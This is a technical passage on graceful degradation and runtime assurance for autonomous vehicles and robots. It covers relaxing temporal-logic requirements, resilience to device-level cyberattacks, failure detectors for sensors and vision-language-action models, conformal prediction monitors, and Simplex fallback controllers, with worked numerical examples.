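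Assumptions about learned components often hold only with some probability. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) extends the five values to claims such as "if *a* always holds with probability at least 0.9, then *g* always holds with probability at least 0.95". If *a* holds only infinitely often with probability at least 0.9, the guarantee weakens to *g* holding infinitely often with probability at least 0.95. The two probabilities stay fixed as the temporal requirements weaken.

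### Relaxing a requirement by the least amount

To bring deadlines and magnitudes back, an engineer can relax the numbers in a signal temporal logic formula. A formula is weaker than another if every run that satisfies the other also satisfies it. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, give rules for weakening each part of a formula, with a cap on each change:

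- lower a minimum threshold, for example from 5 m of altitude to 4 m;
- shorten the interval of "always", so that the condition has to hold for less time;
- lengthen the interval of "eventually", so that the event may happen later.

Weakening "not φ" requires strengthening φ. Chu and colleagues leave the interval of "until" unchanged, arguing that a later deadline may force the first condition to hold for longer. Under the usual definition this is too cautious, because any run that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. An engineer can therefore also relax the recovery formula, by raising the deadline α or lowering the duration β.

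Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle must return to within 1 m of the centre no more than 2 s after leaving that band. After the image freezes, the vehicle leaves the band at 2.1 s and is 1.35 m from the centre when the fallback takes over at 2.7 s. A damaged steering motor moves it back at only 0.1 m/s, so it needs another 3.5 s and re-enters the band at 6.2 s. It has then been outside for 4.1 s, so the smallest achievable relaxation raises the deadline α from 2 s to 4.1 s. A deadline of 10 s would also be achievable, but it would allow almost six seconds of unnecessary delay. The hard limit of 2 m does not change.

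Chu, Koe and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, built a system that does this during operation and also tightens the requirement again when conditions improve. They tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline in murky water with unreliable thrusters. For each requirement, the designer sets the ideal version and the weakest acceptable one:

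| Requirement | Ideal | Weakest acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| When visibility falls below 20 m, come within 10 m of the pipeline | within 5 s | within 15 s |
| Keep thrust above a minimum | 100 N | 50 N |

When a detector reports a failure, an optimiser uses a model of the vehicle to choose the numbers in the relaxed requirement and the next commands together. It measures a relaxation by how much it raises the formula's score on the predicted run. If thrust will be 110 N now and 80 N a second later, "always above 100 N" scores −20. Lowering the threshold to 70 N gives a score of 10, a relaxation of 30. A threshold of 80 N, or slightly below it, would be enough, with a relaxation of only about 20. When conditions improve, the same optimiser looks for the strictest requirement the vehicle can meet, up to the ideal one.

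Ideally, the system would relax the current requirement whenever the environment could make it impossible to meet. Checking this continually would take too long, so the system relaxes the requirement only after an event on a list, such as a thruster failure. A problem that isn't on the list triggers no relaxation, even if the vehicle can no longer meet its requirement.

Chu, Koe and colleagues compared their system with TOMASys, an existing framework with fixed responses such as diving several metres after losing sight of the pipeline. Over 100 randomly generated scenarios, their vehicle inspected an average of 86.1 m of pipeline, compared with 49.6 m for TOMASys, although its results varied more (a standard deviation of 36.7 m against 23.3 m). Its cumulative score on the weakest acceptable requirement was about twice as high for visibility and also higher for thrust. This score is less persuasive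 than the distance because it accumulates from the failure until the vehicle meets the ideal requirement again. A vehicle that comfortably meets the weaker requirement but recovers slowly could therefore score higher than one that recovers at once.

The optimiser added 0.35 s to each control cycle of 0.5 s, a delay more acceptable in a slow submarine than in a car. It failed to find a solution in less than 2% of adaptation cycles, and its model of the vehicle did not include water currents. Chu, Koe and colleagues also consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical requirements such as collision avoidance, because these are non-negotiable.

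### A framework for robots under attack

*A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks* (Giaretta, 2026) analyzes which of its devices a robot can lose, whereas the underwater vehicle's designer relaxes numbers in a formula. "Embodied" here refers to autonomous machines whose perception and action depend on the integrity of their own bodies. The robot has tasks, such as fetching a cube, and goals that protect its body, such as avoiding collisions. Each device has a criticality of 0 (irrelevant), 1 (important) or 2 (required) for each task and goal.

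An intrusion detector estimates how likely it is that an attacker has compromised each device. A device joins the compromised set *S* when this estimate reaches a threshold. In Giaretta's examples the threshold is 0.4 for required devices and 0.8 for the others, so that the robot reacts to weaker evidence about a device it can't do without. Three predicates then classify the situation:

- **Tolerable disruption**, δ(S) = 1: no device in *S* is required for a current task or goal.
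- **Tolerable degradation**, γ(S) = 1: a performance score ψ(S), between 0 and 1, is at or above a threshold. The threshold is stricter if *S* contains a required device.
- **Feasible mitigation**, μ(S) = 1: the robot can isolate, replace or restore some devices in *S* so that disruption and degradation are both tolerable for the rest.

The robot counts as resilient if δ and γ are both 1, or if μ is 1. Otherwise it must halt or enter a safe state.

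Giaretta's example is a wheeled robot with eight cameras and four arms, of which one camera and one arm are required. An attack disables two spare cameras and a spare arm. No required device is in *S*, and an assumed performance score of 0.95 exceeds the threshold of 0.75, so the robot keeps operating. If the attack also disables the required camera, δ falls to 0. The assumed score of 0.9 still exceeds the stricter threshold of 0.85, but a good score is not enough when a required device is disabled. The robot is resilient only because it can give that camera's role to one of the five cameras that still work.

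Labelling devices one by one is a poor way to describe redundancy. Suppose a robot needs at least one of its two identical arms, which is a requirement on the pair. If both arms have criticality 1, δ stays at 1 even when the robot loses both. If both have criticality 2, losing one already counts as intolerable. The performance score could make up for this, but only if whoever defines it includes the case.

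Imrell, Miotto, Giaretta and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, implemented the framework for a simulated PR2, a service robot with two arms and a wheeled base. They sent the robot messages that stopped, slowed or reversed its devices, then recorded whether it finished its task and how long it took. The table shows six of their eight scenarios.

| Attacked devices | Performance score | Threshold | Mitigation | Result |
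|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms, small penalty per device | 0.93 | 0.72 | Not needed | Completed |
| Both arms, large penalty per device | 0.67 | 0.72 | None available | Halted |
| Both arms, large penalty per device | 0.67, then 0.81 | 0.72 | Left arm restored | Completed |
| Left wheels | 0.86 | 0.80 | None available | Halted |
| Left wheels and left arm | 0.70 | 0.80 | None available | Halted |
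| Left wheels and left arm | 0.70, then above the threshold | 0.80 | Left wheels restored | Completed 1.8 s late |

The performance score does not measure how well the robot is doing. It is a formula that subtracts a fixed penalty in the exponent for each compromised device:

$$\psi(S) = e^{-(\alpha_{\text{crit}} k_{\text{crit}} + \alpha_{\text{base}} k_{\text{base}})}$$

Here $k_{\text{crit}}$ is the number of required devices in *S*, $k_{\text{base}}$ is the number of other devices, and the two α values are penalties that the experimenters choose. In the first two scenarios, the robot had to drive to a goal while the same attack held both its arms still. The first run showed that the robot could reach the goal without its arms. In the second run, the framework halted the robot because Imrell and colleagues had raised the penalty from 0.04 to 0.20.

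The other two scenarios attacked required wheels and were meant to show intolerable disruption with tolerable degradation. But with the published penalty of 0.4, losing the left wheels gives a score of 0.67, far below the published threshold of 0.99, so the degradation should have been intolerable too. In the scenario where mitigation repeatedly restored the robot, the task was completed according to the text but halted according to the summary table.

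Imrell and colleagues conclude that the program behaves as the definitions require, and the results support this apart from these inconsistencies. The results are much weaker evidence that the definitions keep a robot safe. Every attack was detected, because the experimenters set both detection thresholds to 0, and every mitigation worked completely. Nobody has yet tested the implementation on a physical robot, where noise and timing could change the outcome.

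### Who sets the order

Each method ranks what a system may lose. Robust LTL has a built-in ranking, in which any finite number of failures is better than endlessly recurring ones. Chu, Koe and colleagues let the designer choose the weakest acceptable requirement on behalf of unnamed stakeholders. Giaretta assumes that the criticality labels are correct and complete. Imrell and colleagues set theirs by hand and suggest that a machine-learning model could supply the values in future. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a good label for that model.

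The choice matters most when two important functions conflict. In an example from Chu, Shedden and colleagues, a drone is carrying a donor organ to a hospital when turbulence drains its battery. One function requires it to land once the charge falls below 10%, and another requires it to deliver the organ in time. If landing has fixed priority, the drone lands safely but the organ may expire. With weakening, the drone could keep flying until the charge reaches 8% and slow down to save power. The operator can set a limit, such as never going below 5%.

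A patient waiting for the organ would presumably prefer weakening both requirements, but people can read a priority list before the flight and object to it. An optimiser that weakens both requirements has to weigh a percentage point of battery charge against a minute of delay. Whoever sets this weighting decides how much risk to impose on people under the flight path for the patient's benefit, and may not notice making that decision because the weighting looks like a scaling factor.

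Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a driverless car in a crowded market square. Waiting until the way is completely clear is safest, but creeping forward makes progress. They argue that regulation should start by mapping who is responsible for what, since trust depends on the team and organisation behind a machine as well as on its technical reliability. For degraded operation, such a map would show who approved each relaxed limit and who bears the added risk. Knowing which limits the vehicle can achieve doesn't entitle engineers to decide which ones pedestrians should accept.

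### When the degraded mode becomes normal

Writing down a weaker requirement also lets an operator rely on it. If the underwater vehicle's damaged thruster still delivers 60 N, the vehicle meets the weakest acceptable requirement on every mission. The system that Chu, Koe and colleagues built would tighten the requirement after a repair, but it doesn't oblige anyone to make the repair. An operator who sees only "requirement met" may reasonably spend the repair money elsewhere.

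It is better to keep the weaker requirement for degraded operation and limit how long it may apply than to define no degraded mode at all. Without a degraded mode, the temptation would disappear, but every failure would count as a violation, and a vehicle that finishes its trip with reduced performance would again be judged the same as one that does not finish.

Limiting the length of each degraded period does not limit the total, because a new period can begin soon after the last one ends. The recovery requirement for the lane-keeping vehicle has the same problem. Engineers can also limit total degraded time, for example to two hours in any hundred hours of operation. They should keep scoring performance against the original requirement during degraded operation, so that the thruster is recorded as 40 N short of that requirement instead of 10 N above the degraded minimum.

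However, an aircraft that has used up its two hours in degraded mode still has to reach a runway. The budget should therefore restrict the start of the next trip, and the weaker requirement should continue to apply until the current trip ends.

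## Detecting a failed sensor or model in time

Every recovery requirement implies a deadline for detecting the failure. For example, a vehicle can't return to its lane within 2 s if its software takes 5 s to detect that the camera has frozen.

### The detection deadline

Suppose a failure occurs at time 0 and the vehicle would reach a limit at time $t_{\text{limit}}$ if nothing intervened. To keep within the limit, the system needs

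$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{handover}} \le t_{\text{limit}}$$

In the lane-keeping example, the vehicle drifts at 0.5 m/s after its camera freezes, so it reaches 1 m after 2.0 s and 2 m after 4.0 s. Handover to the fallback controller takes 0.2 s. The monitor must therefore detect the freeze within 1.8 s to keep the vehicle in its lane, and within 3.8 s to keep it within the hard limit.

The recovery requirement sets a deadline between these two. The vehicle returns as fast as it drifted, so if handover ends at time *h*, it spends 2(*h* − 2) seconds outside the 1 m band. It may spend at most 2 s there, so handover must end by 3.0 s and detection must occur by 2.8 s.

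These deadlines depend on the vehicle's state when the camera freezes. If the vehicle is already 0.6 m from the centre and drifting outwards, it leaves the lane after 0.8 s, so the monitor has only 0.6 s to detect the failure. At 30 m/s, the same heading error produces a drift of 1.5 m/s, and the deadline for the hard limit falls from 3.8 s to about 1.1 s.

Handing control to a person takes longer. If a driver needs 5 s to take over, even instant detection can't keep the vehicle within 2 m. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that monitoring and human intervention give limited protection when detection comes too late or operators lack the information, time or authority to act.

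### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A monitor can detect a frozen camera by predicting what it should report. Suppose a gyroscope and a map give the vehicle's heading relative to the road. The monitor takes the offset the camera reported 3 s ago, adds the sideways motion since then, and compares the result with the current reading. After the freeze, the camera still reports 0 while the prediction grows by 0.5 m every second. The monitor raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a threshold.

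The prediction has to start from a reading old enough for the gap to grow. If the software used the reading from 0.1 s ago, every prediction would soon start from the frozen value, and the gap would never exceed 0.05 m. But heading errors add up over time, so starting from an older reading makes the prediction noisier.

This noise causes false alarms, and a higher threshold reduces them but delays detection. Suppose the monitor checks the gap ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and the gap values in normal driving are independent and normally distributed. The table shows approximate results for two noise levels.

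| Threshold | Needless handovers | Detection time if the standard deviation is 0.1 m | Detection time if it is 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 97 an hour | 0.6 s | 1.2 s |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 48 hours | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 6 standard deviations | 1 in 14,000 hours | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |

Even the highest threshold meets the 1.8 s deadline with the less noisy prediction. With the noisier one, the two higher thresholds let the vehicle leave its lane, though it still returns on time. If the camera freezes once in 1,000 hours, a threshold of 5 standard deviations causes about 21 needless handovers for every necessary one. The ratio would probably be higher in practice, because large errors are often more common than in a normal distribution.

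A monitor with a high threshold can also miss a failure completely. If the vehicle drifts at 0.1 m/s, it moves 0.3 m in 3 s, so the gap never exceeds 0.3 m. With a 0.5 m threshold, the monitor raises no alarm, and the vehicle leaves its lane after 10 s.

A much simpler check, comparing successive images pixel by pixel, would catch the frozen camera within a frame or two, because successive images from a moving vehicle are almost never identical. This check would not help at the roadworks, where the camera works but the network misreads the lane markings.

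### Checking sensors against one another

A gap between a sensor's reading and its predicted value can reveal a fault without showing whether the camera, the gyroscope, the map or the vehicle model is wrong. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, distinguish detecting that something has failed (detection) from determining what failed (identification). Detection is enough for a vehicle that stops after any failure, but one that continues on its remaining sensors also needs identification to determine which of them to trust.

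Diagnostic tests can detect a failed sensor or model, usually by comparing two outputs, such as the obstacles that the camera and the lidar report. If the camera reports no pedestrian and the lidar reports one, the test fails, but either sensor could be wrong.

With three sensors, there are three such tests. If only sensor A is faulty, tests A–B and A–C fail and B–C passes. No other single fault produces this pattern, so the monitor can identify A. But if two faulty sensors agree, the monitor wrongly identifies the working sensor as faulty, as a vote would.

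Antonante and colleagues adapted a theorem about faulty processors in computers to find how many simultaneous faults a set of tests can always identify. If each test compares two items and may pass when both are faulty, the theorem guarantees identification of κ faults among *n* possible ones only when κ is at most (*n* − 1)/2, every possible fault appears in at least κ tests, and certain other conditions hold.

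The approach was tried in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Eighteen tests compared the obstacles reported by the camera, the lidar, the radar and the software that fuses their results. The tests checked for missing or invented obstacles, positions that differed by 2.5 m or more, and conflicting labels, such as "car" and "cyclist". The ten scenarios included an overturned truck and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle.

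This set of tests can identify up to five simultaneous faults if every test fails whenever one of the faults it covers is present. The number falls to three if a test may pass when everything it covers is faulty, and to zero if a test may pass whenever any fault is present.

The best identification method was a probabilistic one that learned how much weight to give each test. It correctly classified 93.3% of the possible faults as present or absent, but this accuracy overstates its performance because most possible faults are absent most of the time. The method found only 67% of the faults that were present, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. A simple rule that always attributed faults to the less reliable sensor reached an accuracy of 92.4%.

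For detection alone, the simple approach of raising an alarm whenever any test failed was correct in 89.1% of cases, compared with 76.7% for the probabilistic method, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A designer whose fallback works after any failure may therefore be better off not trying to identify which failure occurred.

Antonante and colleagues also measured how early the alarm came in a scenario where a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, and the first alarm came 7.19 s before the collision. At 8.43 m/s, the car needed 1.4 s to stop, so the alarm came almost six seconds before the car had to start braking. In ten repetitions at different times of day and in different weather, the average warning was 7.54 s and there were no false alarms. The study did not connect the alarm to the brakes, so it did not test whether the car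 would have stopped in time.

The alarm also stopped before the collision. As the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view, and both the camera and the lidar missed it. All the tests then passed because the two sensors that could still have detected the deer gave matching results. A car that resumed driving whenever the alarm stopped might have continued towards the deer.

### Signs that a learned model is failing

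When the sensors work but the model is wrong, a monitor can check whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the model reports low confidence, or whether several models disagree. Each of these signs can be misleading. An unfamiliar road may be easy to drive on, while roadworks can make one model confidently wrong or lead two similar models to make the same mistake.

Recent studies have tested such signs on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) report in *SAFE* that these models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% of attempts at new ones. Their failure detector is a small neural network that reads the model's internal features, which are the numbers the model computes just before choosing an action. They trained the detector on successful and failed runs and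 tested it on tasks that were not in the training data.

The table shows some of their simulation results for unseen tasks. Each figure is the chance that a failed run gets a higher warning score than a successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Warning sign | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the chosen output | 53.8% | 69.4% | not applicable |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 65.4% | 74.5% | 75.2% |
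| Disagreement between successive plans | not applicable | 81.2% | 69.4% |
| Features closer to failed runs than to successful ones | 69.5% | 84.6% | 70.3% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 73.5% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

OpenVLA's confidence in its own output is almost useless for predicting failure. Sampling ten actions and comparing them works better, but it makes π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, which leaves less time before the deadline. SAFE adds less than a millisecond. Averaged over all the simulation tests, it scores 4 to 5 percentage points higher than the best alternative, but it does not score highest on every model.

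Gu and colleagues also object to treating every unfamiliar input as a failure, since people use general-purpose robots for new tasks. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) nonetheless uses unfamiliar features to detect failures, together with disagreement between overlapping plans. It needs no recorded failures, which are scarce for a reliable robot.

### When did the failure begin?

To check a detector against a deadline, an engineer has to know when each failure began. SAFE's training data only show whether a run succeeded, so its training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, even while the robot is still doing well. For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) reviewed 500 runs from each of three models frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly stopped making progress.

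One failure detector was first trained on automatically detected signs of trouble, such as sudden changes of plan or hardly any movement, and then refined with a small number of hand-labelled runs. For π0 on unseen tasks, it ranked a failing moment above a normal one 90.5% of the time, versus 76.6% for the same version of SAFE. For OpenVLA, its best result was 66.5%, slightly below SAFE's 67.7%.

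For π0, the automatic signs alone were worse than guessing, ranking failing moments above normal ones only 31–42% of the time. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which looks smooth and consistent. OpenVLA tends to stop moving when it fails, and π0-FAST tends to swing its arm about. A monitor designed for one of these failures may therefore classify another as good behaviour.

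SAFE also scored lower in this comparison than in its original tests, reaching 54.5–57.2% across whole runs of OpenVLA on unseen tasks, compared with the 72.5–73.5% reported by Gu and colleagues. Ma and colleagues trained on three tasks and tested on seven, whereas Gu and colleagues held out only three of the ten. The difference suggests that the performance of such detectors depends heavily on how many kinds of task they are trained on.

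Both studies plot detection time as a fraction of the run. At the threshold with the best accuracy, FailureSpot's average alarm came before the average start of failure. This is encouraging, but an average can hide late alarms, and a spurious early alarm still counts as early if the run later fails. A delay of half a 30 s run is 15 s, which is acceptable when a robot has missed a cup but far too long when it is pushing against a person's hand. Checking a detector against a deadline in seconds therefore requires the delay for each failure, including the longest.

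These detectors also detect task failure, which is different from danger. A robot can put the cup on the shelf and hit somebody on the way, so a detector that predicts task outcomes perfectly could still miss a violation of the hard limit.

Identifying the type of failure is even harder than detecting a failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a detector could identify the type after its first alarm. On unseen tasks, versions of the detector were right 19–26% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. On a real robot with unseen tasks, they were right 13–22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A fallback that depends on the type of failure can't yet rely on such a detector.

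### Predicting a violation with conformal prediction

Instead of waiting for a failure, a monitor can predict whether the vehicle is about to violate its requirement. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use a neural network to predict the next part of a run and then compute the score of a signal temporal logic formula on that prediction. Because the prediction may be wrong, they require a safety margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin as follows:

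1. Record a number of calibration runs, say 99, that played no part in training the predictor.
2. At the same moment in each run, predict what follows and compute the requirement's score for the prediction.
3. Compute the score of what really followed and subtract it from the predicted score. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, the margin *C* is the 95th smallest.
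5. In operation, make the same prediction and raise an alarm unless the predicted score is greater than *C*.

With *k* calibration runs and a permitted error rate δ, the margin is the *p*-th smallest error, where

$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. For *k* = 99 and δ = 0.05, this gives 100 × 0.95 = 95.

If the new run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is at most *C*. So, with at least 95% probability, the true score is at least the predicted score minus *C*. This guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but a poor predictor leads to a larger margin and more alarms.

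Suppose *C* is 0.3 m for the requirement |e| ≤ 1. If the predicted score is 0.5 m, the vehicle should have at least 0.2 m to spare. If the predicted score is 0.2 m, the monitor raises an alarm even though the prediction stays inside the lane.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that must stay above an altitude limit for the next two seconds, using 5,680 calibration runs and 100 test runs. The prediction error was within the margin in 96 test runs, and the aircraft never violated the requirement after the monitor accepted a prediction. They also tested two learned lane-keeping controllers on a long bend, with 200 calibration runs for each. The error was within the margin in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller. One controller violated the lane limit once after the monitor accepted the prediction, which the guarantee allows.

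The 95% is an average over all runs. If 5% of runs take place in snow, the monitor could miss every violation in snow and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't mean that 95% of the accepted runs are safe. Out of 1,000 runs, it allows the monitor to accept an average of 50 that go on to violate the requirement. If the monitor accepts only 100 runs, half of them could violate the requirement.

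Guaranteeing 95% coverage takes at least 19 calibration runs, and 99.9% takes at least 999. The guarantee applies to a prediction at one fixed moment, so a monitor that makes 100 predictions during a run has 100 chances to be wrong. The simplest way to guarantee 95% coverage for all of them together is to divide the allowed 5% error probability equally among them, which raises the minimum from 19 runs to 1,999.

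Gu and colleagues use conformal prediction for the opposite purpose, to limit false alarms. They calibrate SAFE's alarm threshold on successful runs so that at most a chosen share of them triggers an alarm. This places no limit on missed failures, so a label such as "95% conformal guarantee" is incomplete unless it specifies which of the two errors is limited.

### When operation no longer resembles calibration

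The ranking argument fails if the new run comes from different conditions than the calibration runs. Suppose engineers calibrate the lane-keeping monitor with a working camera, and the camera's reading then freezes at the lane centre. The predicted score is 1, which exceeds the margin of 0.3 m, so the monitor raises no alarm while the vehicle drifts into the ditch.

Adding runs with frozen cameras to the calibration data may not help. If these runs make up 1% of the data, their errors are among the largest 5%, which engineers leave out when they use the 95th smallest error. Engineers could calibrate separately for frozen cameras, but only if they had thought of that failure.

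Some versions of conformal prediction allow operating conditions to differ from calibration conditions by a limited amount. One measure of this difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two conditions. If the distance is at most 3 percentage points, a monitor calibrated for 95% coverage still has at least 92%. To restore 95%, the engineers can calibrate for 98%, which means setting the margin to the 98th smallest of the 99 errors. Because this is the second-largest error, the margin is wider and the monitor raises more needless alarms.

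The number of runs needed rises steeply as the permitted shift grows. A shift of 4.9 points requires calibrating for 99.9%, which takes at least 999 runs. At 5 points, no number of runs can guarantee 95%.

The engineers also have to justify the bound. It holds if unexpected failures affect at most 3% of runs and the other runs resemble the calibration runs, whatever happens in the failed runs. But the guarantee allows errors in 5% of all runs, so the monitor could miss every one of those failures. Runs with a frozen camera, taken alone, may have almost nothing in common with the calibration runs. The distance is then close to 100 points, and there is no useful guarantee.

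Another version gives more weight to the calibration runs that resemble current conditions. Suppose 10 of 100 calibration runs were in rain, but half of all journeys now are. Each rainy run then counts nine times as much as a dry one. This makes the margin less reliable, because the 100 weighted runs provide only about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. The method cannot adjust for snow if none of the calibration runs were in snow.

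Detectors for robot policies face the same problem. Gu and colleagues calibrate SAFE on familiar tasks and then use it on unfamiliar ones, where the formal limit on false alarms no longer applies. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE to make detection more reliable under such shifts, and it also uses a conformal threshold.

Comparing the camera with the gyroscope doesn't require earlier recordings of a frozen camera. With the less noisy prediction and a threshold of 5 standard deviations, the comparison still raises an alarm about 1 s after the freeze, while the conformal monitor gives a perfect score. The comparison instead assumes that the gyroscope and the map are still correct.

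## Fallback controllers and the return to safe operation

Even when a monitor detects a failure in time, another controller has to keep the vehicle within its hard limit. This fallback controller seldom has to do everything the failed one did. Bagchi and colleagues recommend designing for "just good enough" recovery, in which the system preserves its safety-critical functions and gives up the rest if necessary.

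### The Simplex architecture

Most fallback designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues introduced in the 1990s as a safe way to upgrade control software on a running system. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three components:

- a high-performance controller, which may be learned and doesn't have to guarantee anything;
- a high-assurance fallback controller, which guarantees safety, possibly at the cost of performance;
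- a decision module, which watches the system's state and the proposed commands and chooses between the two controllers.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback and the learned controller don't need equivalent functions. The fallback can therefore be much simpler, and one that only brakes may be enough for a delivery cart.

The decision module has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operating limits. An admissible state is also recoverable if the fallback, starting from it, keeps the system in recoverable states forever. A car one metre from a wall and driving toward it at 10 m/s is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but no brake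 could stop it in time, so the state isn't recoverable.

In each control period, the architecture works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out which states the system could reach before the fallback can act, if it carries out this command.
3. If all of them are in the recoverable set, the module passes the command on.
4. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

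A common shortcut for step 2 is to shrink the recoverable set by the greatest distance the state can move in one period, and to switch as soon as the state is outside the smaller set.

### The recoverable set of a braking vehicle

Suppose a vehicle drives at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, and the fallback brakes at a constant deceleration *a*. The fallback starts after a reaction time $t_r$. Switching is still in time if

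$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,t_r$$

The first term is the braking distance and the second is the distance the vehicle covers before it brakes. Let the reaction time be 0.3 s, made up of 0.1 s until the next check and 0.2 s for the handover.

| Speed | Distance needed on a dry road (a = 5 m/s²) | Distance needed on a wet road (a = 2.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4 m | 6.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 13 m | 23 m |
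| 20 m/s | 46 m | 86 m |

Once the vehicle is braking, it only needs d ≥ v²/2a. It also stays in the set, because in *s* seconds of braking it travels vs − as²/2 and its braking distance shrinks by the same amount. Any spare distance at the start of braking therefore remains until it stops.

The formula assumes that the speed stays constant during the reaction time, but a learned controller may be accelerating the vehicle. If a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s can accelerate at 2 m/s², it can reach 10.6 m/s and cover 3.1 m during the 0.3 s reaction time. It then needs 11.2 m to stop, so the decision module must switch at 14.3 m instead of 13 m.

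No switching rule helps if the vehicle is outside the set when the obstacle appears. If a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead, the vehicle covers 3 m before braking and is still moving at 3.2 m/s when it reaches her. The set therefore also limits speed on an empty street. Where someone could step out 12 m ahead, the vehicle may drive at no more than about 9.5 m/s.

### What the proof covers

The proof for the whole system assumes that the system starts in the recoverable set, that the decision module has an accurate enough estimate of the state and checks it often enough, that the fallback keeps the system in the set, and that the equations of motion describe the vehicle correctly. Under these assumptions, the system never enters an inadmissible state.

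This safety proof for Simplex makes no assumptions about the learned controller. It would still hold if the controller issued random commands, though the vehicle would then spend most of its time braking. The proof therefore doesn't establish whether the learned controller drives well, how often the fallback must take over, or whether the vehicle reaches its destination.

The fallback doesn't have to be verified in advance either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. Before accepting a command, the decision module checks that a sequence of fallback commands would keep the system safe afterwards. If the check fails, the system follows the last sequence that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe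 commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Instead of the fallback, the checking program and its model of the aircraft have to be proven correct.

### Proving recovery and handing control back

In the original design, the fallback controller stays in control permanently after taking over. But a car that brakes for a pedestrian should drive on when she has crossed, so engineers also need a rule for handing control back. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) defines such a rule and automates the proof that the system recovers.

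They rank situations by risk. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the levels depend on how much distance remains beyond the braking distance, measured in seconds of travel. With thresholds of 3, 2 and 1 s and a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², a car at 10 m/s has these levels:

| Level | Distance to the crossing | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 36.25 m or more | The learned controller drives |
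| Safe | 26.25 to 36.25 m | The fallback takes over |
| Unsafe | 16.25 to 26.25 m | The car may pass through this level while recovering |
| Bad | Less than 16.25 m | The car must never get here |

The levels are conservative, because a car on the border of "bad" could still stop 10 m before the crossing. Below that border, Nigam and Talcott expect other mechanisms, such as emergency brakes, to act.

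A system is recoverable within *t* checks if it never reaches "bad" and if, *t* checks after any moment at "safe", it is at "safer" or better. Proving this directly would mean examining endless drives at every instant. Nigam and Talcott show that three smaller proofs are enough:

- the checks are frequent enough that the car can't dip into "bad" and out again between two of them;
- the car can't jump past "safe" between two checks, which would leave the fallback inactive;
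- a single recovery, starting anywhere in "safe", succeeds within *t* checks without reaching "bad".

A drive with many recoveries is then a sequence of single recoveries, so a proof for one extends to the whole drive by induction. The program represents speeds and positions as symbols with stated ranges, such as 0 to 10 m/s, and searches for a counterexample. The search is complete, so if it finds none, the claim holds for every value in those ranges.

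The first attempt failed because the program found a case where a car was moving very slowly about 0.5 m from the crossing. The levels almost coincide there because they all depend on speed. Nigam and Talcott then counted very slow and very distant cars as "safer". With checks every 0.1 s, the program proved that the car always recovers within five checks, but not always within four.

A hand calculation with full braking gives the same numbers. The worst case within "safe" is a car travelling at 10 m/s, 26.25 m from the crossing. After 0.4 s it has slowed to 6.8 m/s and is 22.89 m away, which is less than the 23.29 m that "safer" requires at that speed. After 0.5 s it is 22.25 m away and needs only 20.25 m.

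If the fallback returned control at the same distance at which it took over, the car could switch between controllers several times a second. A wider gap between "safe" and "safer" prevents this but lengthens the recovery. When Nigam and Talcott raised the highest threshold from 3 s to 5 s, the car no longer recovered within five checks. By the same hand calculation, recovery would take about 0.75 s, or eight checks.

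Sensor errors also limit what can be proved. The car still recovers within five checks if its estimate of the pedestrian's position is wrong by up to 12.5% of the distance, but not if the error can reach 33%. The results were weaker for a car following another. If the leader may brake at 5 m/s², single recoveries succeeded only with a fallback that always brakes as hard as it can. The program also ran out of time before showing that the checks were frequent enough, so the full guarantee remains unproved in that case.

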